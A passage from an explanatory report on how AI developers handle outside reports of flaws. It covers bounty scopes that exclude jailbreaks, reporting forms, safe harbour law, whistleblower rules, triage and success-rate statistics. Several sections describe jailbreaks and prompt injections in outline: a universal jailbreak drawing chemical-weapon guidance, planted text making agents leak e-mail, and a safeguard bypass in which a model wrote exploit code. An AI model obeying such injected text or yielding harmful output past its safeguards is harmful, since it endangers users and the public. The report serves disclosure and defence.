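The team also sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles. The 46 vendors (17%) in the "proactive" group tell researchers how to report at least some AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports and publish examples or testing guides. Another 29, such as Amazon and Apple, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub at the time, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing. Despite the group's name, a vendor in it can still exclude jailbreaks, as Google does.

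The largest group is the 115 "silent" vendors (44%), which have a reporting channel but don't mention AI in their policies. They may still fix an AI flaw that someone reports. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy had no rule on AI flaws. Of the silent vendors, 49 use bounty platforms that have added categories for AI flaws to their forms, but a researcher who chooses the right category may still not know whether the company wants the report.

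The "restrictive" group of 103 vendors (39%) consists of the 96 without a channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright. Some refusals may not last. For example, Nubank, a Brazilian bank, described its language model applications as temporarily out of scope.

Policies that mention AI tend to be better in other ways. Of these 48 policies, 65% gave a time frame for responding, compared with 31% of the policies that didn't mention AI, and 67% had a safe harbour clause, compared with 18%. Companies with experienced security teams are probably more likely both to mention AI and to write better policies, so these figures don't show that mentioning AI improves a policy.

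It can also be unclear where to send a report when a product is built on another company's model. If a shopping assistant gives dangerous advice, the cause may be the shop's own software or the model it rents, and the researcher may have no way to find out whose model it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that the shop either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or publicly name its supplier.

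### Comparing the policies with incidents

Piao and colleagues then compared the flaws vendors accept with what had gone wrong in practice. They started with 1,130 entries up to 2024 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. After removing duplicates, they kept 320 incidents that involved vendors in their sample.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about such content. Model theft and adversarial examples, which were prominent in the policies of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, each accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

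This comparison is weak evidence that companies have the wrong priorities, because the database relies on news coverage and public submissions and so contains many failures that were easy to see. The press is likely to report a chatbot's racist answer, while a company that discovers the theft of its model may keep quiet about it. Some kinds of incident may also be rare because outsiders reported the flaws in time. The comparison is more useful for showing what a vulnerability channel will miss. A company that accepts only security flaws needs another way to learn about the harmful answers its users encounter. Piao and colleagues recommend a dedicated safety channel and monitoring of how people use the product.

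### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Vendors in the same study gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight said the flaws had no demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said nobody could reliably reproduce the flaws. Four considered the risk low, and two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't fix the flaws directly.

Google has explained most fully which flaws it accepts. Google's (2023) scope table for its AI products excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session but accepted prompt injections that a victim can't see and that change the victim's account. A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* announced plans to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other excluded flaws. By March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also excluded harmful answers whose content was already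 available online.

In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate Google reward programme for AI flaws. Two Google security managers admitted that the scope of the earlier rewards had not always been clear, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The new programme still excluded jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it also excluded prompt injections, but that seems too broad, since Longpre and colleagues found that Google accepted three of its four categories of prompt attack and sent only content violations elsewhere. Google bases rewards on an attack's result, so one that changes a victim's data in a flagship product such as Gemini can earn $20,000, while a jailbreak that produces a recipe for poison earns nothing.

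Google makes a serious case for this rule. A reward programme works well when a report identifies a defect that the company can confirm, repair and pay for within a reasonable time. Google argues that jailbreaks don't fit this pattern, because they affect only the session of the person who uses them and because preventing all of them may be impossible. Reducing them takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. If Google paid for every prompt that worked, it could keep paying for new variations without changing the model's underlying tendency. Engineers retraining a model need many examples, each with the model's name and the context of the conversation, and Google wants to collect these through the feedback tools in its products. Large numbers of complaints about bad answers could also delay the reports about stolen data that the programme exists to find.

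If some fixes are quick, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply, one good report can be very useful, provided it describes the method and not just a single bad answer. Google's argument about the user's own session makes sense for an insult or a false statement, which only the user sees, but it is much weaker when the user asks for a nerve agent, because the people at risk are outside the session.

Even if Google is right that jailbreaks take years to reduce, that is mainly a reason not to pay for each one or promise a date for the fix. Google could still provide a form for researchers to explain a universal jailbreak to someone qualified to read it. OpenAI's change of policy also weakens the case for excluding jailbreaks completely. It once argued that problems with a model's behaviour were unsuitable for bug bounties, but it now pays for certain severe jailbreaks, as Anthropic does.

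Like Google, Meta and xAI (which now operates as SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks and other content problems from their disclosure programmes, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026. Microsoft had changed its rules on AI flaws more often than any other vendor in Piao and colleagues' study, and by August 2025 it had published a table for grading their severity. The table helps researchers predict how Microsoft would rank a flaw it accepts. Whether Microsoft accepts jailbreaks that only produce harmful text is a separate question.

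### Feedback buttons and an unanswered e-mail

Companies that exclude jailbreaks from their main programmes often tell researchers to report them through another route. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of these routes at Google and one at xAI. The only account of these attempts is their own, and they are campaigning for better reporting channels.

At Google, the researchers first used the thumbs-down button under an answer, which let them label the answer as offensive or unsafe, or as a harmful action. Google didn't acknowledge the report or give them a way to track it. They also looked at the form for legal complaints, where users must explain why the content is unlawful in their country. Google warns on the form that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither route had a place to describe a jailbreak method. This is a serious defect for universal jailbreaks, because the developer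 would receive one bad answer and might never learn that the same technique works on hundreds of other questions.

xAI's bounty rules direct reports about model behaviour to a safety e-mail address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to this address, with screenshots of several extremely harmful answers. They included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received an automated reply and nothing else.

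Someone at xAI may have read the message and acted on it without replying. But the reporter can't tell whether that happened or nobody read it, so he doesn't know whether the danger is over, whether he should warn someone else or when he could safely publish anything.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence. If a company records that its model is dangerous and someone is later hurt, the victim's lawyers could use the record to argue negligence. The pair cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that this could deter developers from documenting risks. The incentive is real, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no evidence that it influenced xAI. An understaffed safety team would explain the missing reply equally well.

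### What a useful report contains

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need more than the model's name to act on a report. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and has settings such as extended thinking, in which it reasons at length before answering. People can use it on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product, and the safeguards may differ among these. Developers also want to know where the reporter is, because different laws may apply.

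For the chemical weapons jailbreak, the researcher should therefore give the version, settings, access route and date. She should describe the method, list the kinds of request it worked on, and say how many times she tried it and how often it succeeded. She should also explain who could be harmed and why the answers would help an attacker more than an ordinary web search. If the product shows a session identifier, she should include it so the developer can find the conversation in its records, which may reduce how much dangerous text she has to send. She should mention any plans to publish and any other models on which the jailbreak worked.

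ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes how AI tools have made it easy to write detailed reports of little value. Google responded by lowering standard rewards for Chrome and asking for concise reports with a clear proof of concept. These changes concern ordinary software, but a team that receives jailbreak reports has the same reason to prefer a short description and a measured success rate to long transcripts.

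The existing forms don't make this easy. Longpre and colleagues audited 12 prominent reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, government and security bodies, and public incident databases. They found five recurring problems:

- Researchers have trouble finding the forms and learning what will happen to a report. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's HackerOne form, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database.
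- The systems accept different things and classify them differently. Some take only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and OpenAI has more than one form that may cover the same problem.
- The forms range from 7 fields, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, to 53, on the form of MITRE ATLAS, a project that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Most ask for the model's name but have no separate fields for the version or access route.
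- Organisations share too little. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for coordinating with others, but there is little evidence that AI developers pass reports to their competitors.
- Only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on reports that involve sexual images of children.

Only two of the forms, CERT/CC's and Google's, have a field for whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to. Recipients said they need this information to decide which reports to handle first, since a jailbreak that is about to appear on social media can't wait a month.

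### How the FLARE-AI form works

Longpre and colleagues designed their own form, FLARE-AI, to deal with these problems. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Those who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. The form therefore opens with a few questions, and the answers determine which fields appear later.

The first step has three yes-or-no questions. One asks whether the flaw involves sexual material depicting children, real or synthetic. If the answer is yes, the form stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. The other two ask whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw. Together, these two answers determine the type of report:

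| | Someone could use the flaw maliciously | No malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has occurred** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The unused chemical weapons jailbreak is a vulnerability under this scheme, so the researcher sees questions about what an attacker would try to do and what access they would need. Someone reporting a chatbot that gave harmful mental health advice to a user who asked in good faith would file a real-world incident report and skip the questions about attackers. Neither needs to know the official definition of a vulnerability.

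The form has eight steps. The second asks for the affected system and, optionally, contact details. After the reporter selects a product, the form links to the company's usage rules so that she can identify which rule the behaviour may break. If she selects a broad type of harm, such as psychological harm, a list of more specific ones appears. In the last step, she can download the report and choose who should receive it. Only six fields are required, but a detailed report can use up to 30.

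Several features came from the consultation. Security researchers tested early versions using flaws they had already found, and asked for an "unknown" option because they couldn't always identify the system. The designers also changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original could make reporters feel they were admitting to breaking the rules.

These trials helped remove confusing questions from the form, but they didn't measure whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). For most companies, a researcher would still have to download her report, find the right address and send it herself.

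## Protecting the people who report

A researcher who finds a jailbreak by repeatedly asking a model for help with chemical weapons has broken its developer's rules, and her report is evidence that she did. A developer that wants such reports can offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, ban or report people who test its systems in good faith and within stated rules. The promise binds only that developer, so another company could still sue her and a prosecutor could still charge her.

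### What an outside tester risks

Developers' terms of service include usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the work that had exposed flaws in their models, including jailbreaking. These terms apply equally to academics, although the companies wrote them to deter criminals.

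| Risk to the tester | Promise that reduces it | What the promise can't remove |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the usage policy | Waiver of the terms for research within stated rules | Terms of other companies whose services she used |
| Closed account | No penalties for good-faith research, plus a right of appeal | Lost work while she waits for the appeal |
| Claim under computer-misuse law | Statement that the research is authorised, and no lawsuit | Prosecution, and claims by other companies |
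| Claim under anti-circumvention law | No lawsuit for bypassing technical protections | Claims by other copyright owners, and prosecution in some cases |
| Possession of illegal material | None | Prosecution |

The developer can remove most of the contract and account risks because it wrote the terms and controls the accounts. It needs to promise separately not to ban the researcher, since a promise not to sue doesn't rule out a ban. A researcher who tests a jailbreak through another company's product, such as a shop's assistant built on the developer's model, also needs that company's permission.

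The main American computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows prosecutions and civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. It is uncertain whether jailbreaking counts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to use a system doesn't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. That helps a researcher who typed prompts into her own account. But the court left open whether a contract, and not just a technical barrier, can put parts of a system off limits.

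A statement that the research is authorised is therefore more useful than a promise not to sue. The offence depends on a lack of authorisation, so the statement also gives the researcher an argument against prosecution, although the prosecutor doesn't have to accept it.

Since May 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been that prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. CyberScoop still described this as the department's position in 2026. The policy covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. It is unclear whether a jailbreak that produces a recipe for poison counts as either, and such jailbreaks are hard to fit into the CVE system for the same reason. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, foreign governments or companies with civil claims, and the department can withdraw it.

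Researchers also face a risk under Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and a developer might argue that its safeguards are such a measure. The Librarian of Congress considers exemptions every three years, and an existing one covers good-faith security research. For work on someone else's computer system, however, the exemption requires the owner's authorisation, which a person testing a hosted model may not have.

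Researchers asked for a further exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Librarian refused in October 2024, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office accepted that the research was important but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. This reasoning is partly reasonable, since an exemption would not have made companies reopen closed accounts. But the refusal leaves AI researchers without the clear protection they requested, at least until the next set of exemptions, due in October 2027.

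### The argument for a safe harbour

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary promises, one legal and one about accounts. They also supplied wording that a company could copy.

Under the legal promise, the developer would not threaten or sue anyone whose research follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, bring no DMCA claim and waive any conflicting terms of use. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

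The account promise, which the paper calls a technical safe harbour, would commit the developer to making all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers. The developer would offer a transparent appeal against suspensions and restore accounts it had closed wrongly. It would also promise not to restrict research because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, report what they found promptly and avoid harming users. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would break the law. Both promises would cover any behaviour that the usage policy prohibits, so they would apply to jailbreaks as well as security bugs. The paper's most important condition is that the company should not decide alone who acted in good faith.

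The researchers who said companies were deterring research based this mostly on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Some people waited until others had published similar work without trouble, then copied their methods. Others picked milder subjects, such as harmful text instead of harmful images, or told only close contacts about their findings. Much of the research concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which people can download and test without risking an account suspension, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax.

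The authors also knew of account suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but described one case in which an artist was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist without warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had difficulty opening new accounts because the company had also blocked credit cards and e-mail addresses.

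This is good evidence that suspensions happened, but it doesn't show how common they were. The paper acknowledges that its sample leaves out people who were too afraid to start a project, so it could easily understate the problem. The sample also consists of people who wanted the rules changed. The evidence of legal danger is less direct. The paper cites earlier threats against security researchers and OpenAI's argument in court that *The New York Times* had in effect hacked ChatGPT while gathering evidence for its copyright lawsuit.

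Three of the authors took the argument to policymakers in June 2024. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) wrote that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research. Eight months later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

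The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* had 34 authors, including some from Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and the Software Engineering Institute. It proposed safe harbour together with a standard report, bounties for flaws and a central body to pass reports to the affected companies. Longpre and Appel explain in their summary that terms against "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" could also deter research if read broadly. Anyone who uses a script to measure a jailbreak's success rate could breach a ban on automatic collection.

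The 2025 paper recommends that developers refrain from legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the rules. This protects researchers better than a promise that covers only those the company judges to be acting in good faith, because the company has to find a violation before it can act.

### What current policies cover

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action against anyone who "in our sole determination" makes a good-faith effort to research and disclose vulnerabilities under the policy. It will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows its guidelines, but it makes the final decision. A year earlier, Longpre and colleagues had criticised leaving this decision to the company.

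The policy covers technical vulnerabilities in Anthropic's websites and systems. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", although it invites people to e-mail jailbreaks to a separate address. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026 repeats the legal promise and also excludes jailbreaks. Because the promise protects research "in accordance with this Policy", it may not protect a researcher who looks for jailbreaks. She could argue that Anthropic has little ground to object when it asks for jailbreaks by e-mail, but relying on that argument in court would be risky.

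Neither policy promises to leave her account open. Both also require her to comply with all applicable laws, and neither states that her testing is authorised under the CFAA. If Anthropic or a court considered jailbreaking unauthorised access, her jailbreaking might disqualify her from the protection she needed for it.

OpenAI's bounty policy, in a copy from November 2025, was more generous. It put jailbreaks "strictly out of scope" for rewards but promised safe harbour for "model issues research" that followed the policy. It also authorised testing under its rules and took precedence over any conflicting agreement. The written policy therefore gave jailbreak testers legal protection, even though the programme did not pay them. OpenAI had first extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, which is the clearest sign that the proposal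 had some effect.

Longpre and colleagues thought the scope of OpenAI's promise remained ambiguous, and the later policy is also ambiguous. It tells researchers to test only systems that are in scope, but it excludes model behaviour from the scope. The sensible reading is that researchers may test ChatGPT for jailbreaks but won't be paid for finding them. Researchers must also keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI authorises their release, so publishing earlier could put their protection at risk.

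OpenAI (2026) launched a separate bounty for safety problems in March 2026. It too excludes jailbreaks, except in private campaigns that researchers apply to join. Researchers accepted into a campaign have a clearer invitation to test than those working outside one.

Longpre and colleagues' 2024 comparison listed Google as having a bug bounty but no legal safe harbour covering Gemini. Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI reward programme. It invites people to report them through feedback buttons, but this invitation includes no promise not to sue testers or suspend their accounts. Google's policies give jailbreak testers less protection than OpenAI's do.

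Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise conclude that researchers in the industry generally may not feel safe disclosing a jailbreak, because finding one violates the usage policy and the safe harbour may not cover issues a company excludes from its security channel.

In January, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording to deal with this. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant a limited exemption from restrictive terms of service. It also promises to support the researcher if a third party pursues a claim over authorised research. The wording applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls.

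According to HackerOne's guide, the safe harbor text covers tests of "safety bypasses", which include jailbreaks. The platform's older Gold Standard Safe Harbor covers conventional security research. The guide cites the 2025 paper with 34 authors as one source of the recommendations it follows. It also recommends that a company not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and never withdraw protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, the guide recommends that they look to the security field's best practices.

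HackerOne applies its Gold Standard safe harbour to new programmes by default, but companies must opt in to its AI safe harbour. Adopting the AI safe harbour doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company can authorise jailbreak research and still refuse to accept or pay for the reports. Anthropic hosts its bounty on HackerOne, but the field for adoption of the AI safe harbour is blank in the platform's record of the May 2026 policy. The policy's "sole determination" clause also conflicts with HackerOne's advice.

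Some ordinary software companies make firmer commitments than these AI developers. GitHub, which hosts software code, promises not to take civil or criminal action, or notify the police, over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. It also grants a limited exemption from its site policies. The wording was written for security research, but an AI developer could extend it to jailbreaks with little redrafting.

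### Attackers who claim to be researchers

Developers have good reason to be cautious about letting researchers ask a model how to make nerve agents without losing their accounts, because people who want the weapons will claim to be researchers.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on what a person did, not who they claim to be. They take this idea from an earlier proposal to protect researchers who study social media platforms. Somebody who shared the recipe or never reported the jailbreak would have broken the rules and could not claim safe harbour. The company could still sue, and criminal law would still apply.

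Reviewing a case after the fact works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions. A company can wait for the facts before it decides whether to sue, but by the time someone reviews an account, the model may already have given an attacker harmful instructions. Safe harbour doesn't require the developer to switch off its safeguards, since the researcher is testing whether they work. But if the developer leaves accounts open through a hundred blocked requests, an attacker also gets a hundred attempts.

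Developers can reduce this danger by asking testers to register, as Anthropic does for its security bounty. Participants must create their test accounts with a HackerOne e-mail alias and attach their HackerOne username to their requests, so Anthropic can tell their traffic from an unknown attacker's. Registration ties the activity to someone with a reputation on the platform, though it doesn't prove good intentions.

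Longpre and colleagues propose a more ambitious scheme in which universities, non-profits or government bodies would approve researchers. They suggest starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing resources with researchers. Each organisation would have its own access keys, so the developer could trace misuse to the organisation that approved the researcher. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

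The drawback is that companies might partner with only a few friendly institutions. Even with a wide range of partners, approval would suit professors much better than independent hobbyists, who also find jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues had the impression that knowing an OpenAI employee helped people get into the company's existing access programme, while others never heard back.

If a developer doesn't want to share decisions about access, it can offer a proper appeal. Longpre and colleagues recommend published criteria, a deadline, reasons for each decision and preferably an independent reviewer. They compared seven companies in 2024 and found evidence of an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

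Whether a developer should require researchers to register in advance probably depends on the danger. Review after the fact should be enough for someone who gets a chatbot to insult people or write phishing e-mails. For jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons, a developer can reasonably insist on registration before it promises to leave an account open. That doesn't justify punishing a researcher who found such a jailbreak without registering and reported it at once, and if the developer bans her, she probably won't report the next one she finds.

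### Anonymous reports

A researcher who doesn't trust these promises may prefer to report anonymously, but few of the main reporting systems allow it. Even if she leaves her name off the form, the developer may still be able to identify her. Hosted models usually require an account, so if she includes the session identifier or the exact prompts and time, which help engineers reproduce the jailbreak, the developer can look up who sent them.

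Someone who wants to report a flaw anonymously can leave out any identifier that could reveal who they are and describe the method in general terms, but this makes the report harder to check. They may also lose the reward, because the company has to know whom it is paying. Anthropic's bounty rules, for example, exclude people on US sanctions lists.

Developers can make anonymous reporting more useful by letting reporters answer questions without giving their names. Longpre and Appel recommend an interface that allows this while the company reproduces and fixes the flaw, and they point out that a plain company e-mail address doesn't. By default, the FLARE-AI form from Longpre and colleagues creates the report without storing it on a server or asking who the reporter is.

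Many researchers want credit for their work and need only confidentiality: the company knows their name but doesn't pass it on. Anthropic promises this unless the law or a court requires disclosure. GitHub shares identifying information with a third party only if the researcher gives written permission. It shares the substance of a report only after the third party has promised not to take legal action against the researcher. GitHub's policy would be useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because the developer that received the report could warn the others without exposing the researcher to legal action from them.

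### Material that is illegal to possess

No company can authorise someone to possess child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues treat possession as a strict-liability problem, meaning that good intentions are no defence. In some countries the ban also covers synthetic images. A researcher who deliberately gets an image model to produce one may commit separate crimes by generating the image, keeping it and attaching it to her report.

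For most jailbreaks, a developer wants enough output to confirm that the safeguard failed. But here the researcher should not try to produce an example, and if she comes across one by accident, she should stop and avoid copying or forwarding it. The FLARE-AI form turns such reports away for this reason, and Google directs people to its form for illegal content. In the United States, these reports usually go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

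As a result, outsiders can barely test some of the most harmful behaviour of image and video models. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue clear guidelines for testing models that may generate illegal content and, where appropriate, to create safe harbours of their own. They thought protection from criminal charges might require a statute. A policy like the Justice Department's would be quicker to introduce but would give researchers less certainty.

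Text can also create legal risk in some countries. Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offence unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Safety research might well count as a reasonable excuse, but a court would decide that, not the developer. This gives the researcher with the chemical weapons jailbreak another reason to stop as soon as she knows it works.

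### Employees and contractors

Some of the people who know about a dangerous jailbreak work for the developer. An engineer may read an outside researcher's report, conclude that it is serious and watch managers set it aside. The engineer doesn't need a safe harbour to test the model, but could lose their job for speaking up and has usually signed a confidentiality agreement.

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees for making certain reports, and from using contracts to prevent those reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

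Large frontier developers must also have an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports from covered employees. The company must send the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation and inform its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

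These protections could cover an employee who tells the attorney general that the company ignored the chemical weapons jailbreak, even though the company has no incident to report. The employee would have a stronger case if the company had promised in its published framework to investigate such reports.

The term "covered employee" includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who hears about the jailbreak from a customer probably doesn't qualify, nor does a contractor hired to test the model. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected violations of the law, but it may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees for going to a journalist.

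The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including employees, former employees, job applicants, trainees, self-employed contractors and people who work for subcontractors, provided they learned of the problem through their work. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People can also report directly to the authorities. They are protected if they go public in certain circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public.

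Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of infringements of the AI Act. The AI Office opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025 and accepts anonymous reports there. The directive generally shields people from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed they had to break it to reveal the infringement. It doesn't excuse a separate crime committed to get the information, such as breaking into a colleague's account.

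A contract tester in Dublin who learned that a developer was ignoring a universal jailbreak would therefore have better protection than one in San Francisco. But the tester would have to report a suspected breach of EU law, such as a failure to reduce systemic risk, not just the jailbreak. The directive probably doesn't help the outside researcher. She found the flaw as a customer, and unless testing models is her work, she would struggle to show that she learned of it in a work-related context. She has to rely on whatever safe harbour the developer offers.

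## Checking a report and grading its severity

When the chemical weapons jailbreak reaches the right inbox, someone at the company has to find out whether it works, whether anyone has reported it before, how dangerous it is and who should deal with it. Security teams call this triage. The developer does most of it in private, and the reporter usually learns only the result.

### From the inbox to an owner

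The triager first tries to reproduce the attack by running the reporter's prompts on the model version she named, with the same settings and access route, and counting how often they work. If the model refuses every time, either the report is wrong or the developer has changed something since she sent it. The date and session identifier in her report help the triager tell which.

Next, the triager looks for duplicates. Two software reports are duplicates if the same faulty code is behind both. Duplicate jailbreaks are harder to identify because two prompts may exploit the same weakness even if they share few words, or different weaknesses even if they look alike. The company can test whether a change that blocks one prompt also blocks the other, but only once it has a fix. Until then it has to guess, and a wrong guess can cost the second reporter her reward, since bounty programs usually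 pay only the first person to report a flaw.

To judge the harm, the triager has to work out what the answers would let someone do that they couldn't do before. For the chemical weapons jailbreak, this takes a chemist, because a security engineer can see that the model answered but can't tell whether the answer would work.

The developer then has to assign the report to a team with the authority to make changes. If planted text makes an agent leak its user's e-mail, the remedy might be a better classifier or tighter limits on what the agent can do, and different teams may control the two. At OpenAI, the safety and security bounty teams both triage reports to the safety programme and can move a report from one programme to the other, so the reporter doesn't have to pick the right one.

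Finally, the company should tell the reporter what it decided and why. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI, which has personal contacts at many of them, but dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A reporter without such contacts probably can't expect better treatment.

### How often an attack has to work

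Because a model's answers vary, the triager needs a rule for how often an attack must succeed. Under OpenAI's safety bounty rules, a prompt injection that hijacks someone's agent or makes it leak sensitive information must be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

Suppose a researcher tries her injection ten times and it works seven times. Her success rate is 70%, which looks comfortably above the limit, but ten trials are few, and an attack that really works less than half the time could do this well by luck. A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of trials and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

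(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Successes | Trials | 95% Wilson interval | Shows a rate above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 40% to 89% | No |
| 9 | 10 | 60% to 98% | Yes |
| 21 | 30 | 52% to 83% | Yes |
| 70 | 100 | 60% to 78% | Yes |

Seven successes in ten trials don't show whether the injection meets the rule. The same success rate over 30 trials is just enough to show that it does. An attack that works 55% of the time would need nearly 400 trials, so researchers with a borderline result may do better to improve the attack than to keep repeating it. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the model doesn't change during them, which an outsider can't check on a hosted service.

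OpenAI's announcement gives no minimum number of trials and doesn't mention confidence intervals. A triager may try the attack a few times and accept it if it mostly works. This is quick, but an injection with a true success rate near 50% could then be accepted or rejected by chance.

A threshold like this makes reports easier to handle. If an attack works half the time, an engineer can confirm it in minutes and soon tell whether a fix has stopped it. If it works once in a hundred attempts, a hundred failures after the fix are weak evidence that the fix worked, because the unfixed attack would fail that many times in a row more than a third of the time.

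The threshold is a poor measure of danger, though. If an injection works on 5% of agents and 10,000 of them read the planted text, it hijacks about 500. An attacker can also retry a jailbreak, and one that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. The attacker still has to recognise the good answer, and the developer may detect the attempts and close the account first. But a company that rejected every jailbreak with a success rate below 50% would reject some that a patient attacker could use. OpenAI's rule doesn't raise this problem directly, since its public programme excludes jailbreaks.

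Reporters should also explain what their success rate measures. A jailbreak that gets a model to answer one question in eight of ten attempts has a success rate of 80%, and so does one that gets it to answer eight of ten different questions, but only the second result is evidence of a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI uses the second kind of rate in its public ranking of safeguards. An attack counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

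### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A success rate doesn't measure how much harm the answers could do. In June 2026, a leading model went offline for almost three weeks because of a disagreement on this point.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

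The government heard about the report and acted on Friday 12 June. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A letter that arrived in the late afternoon then barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the order as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

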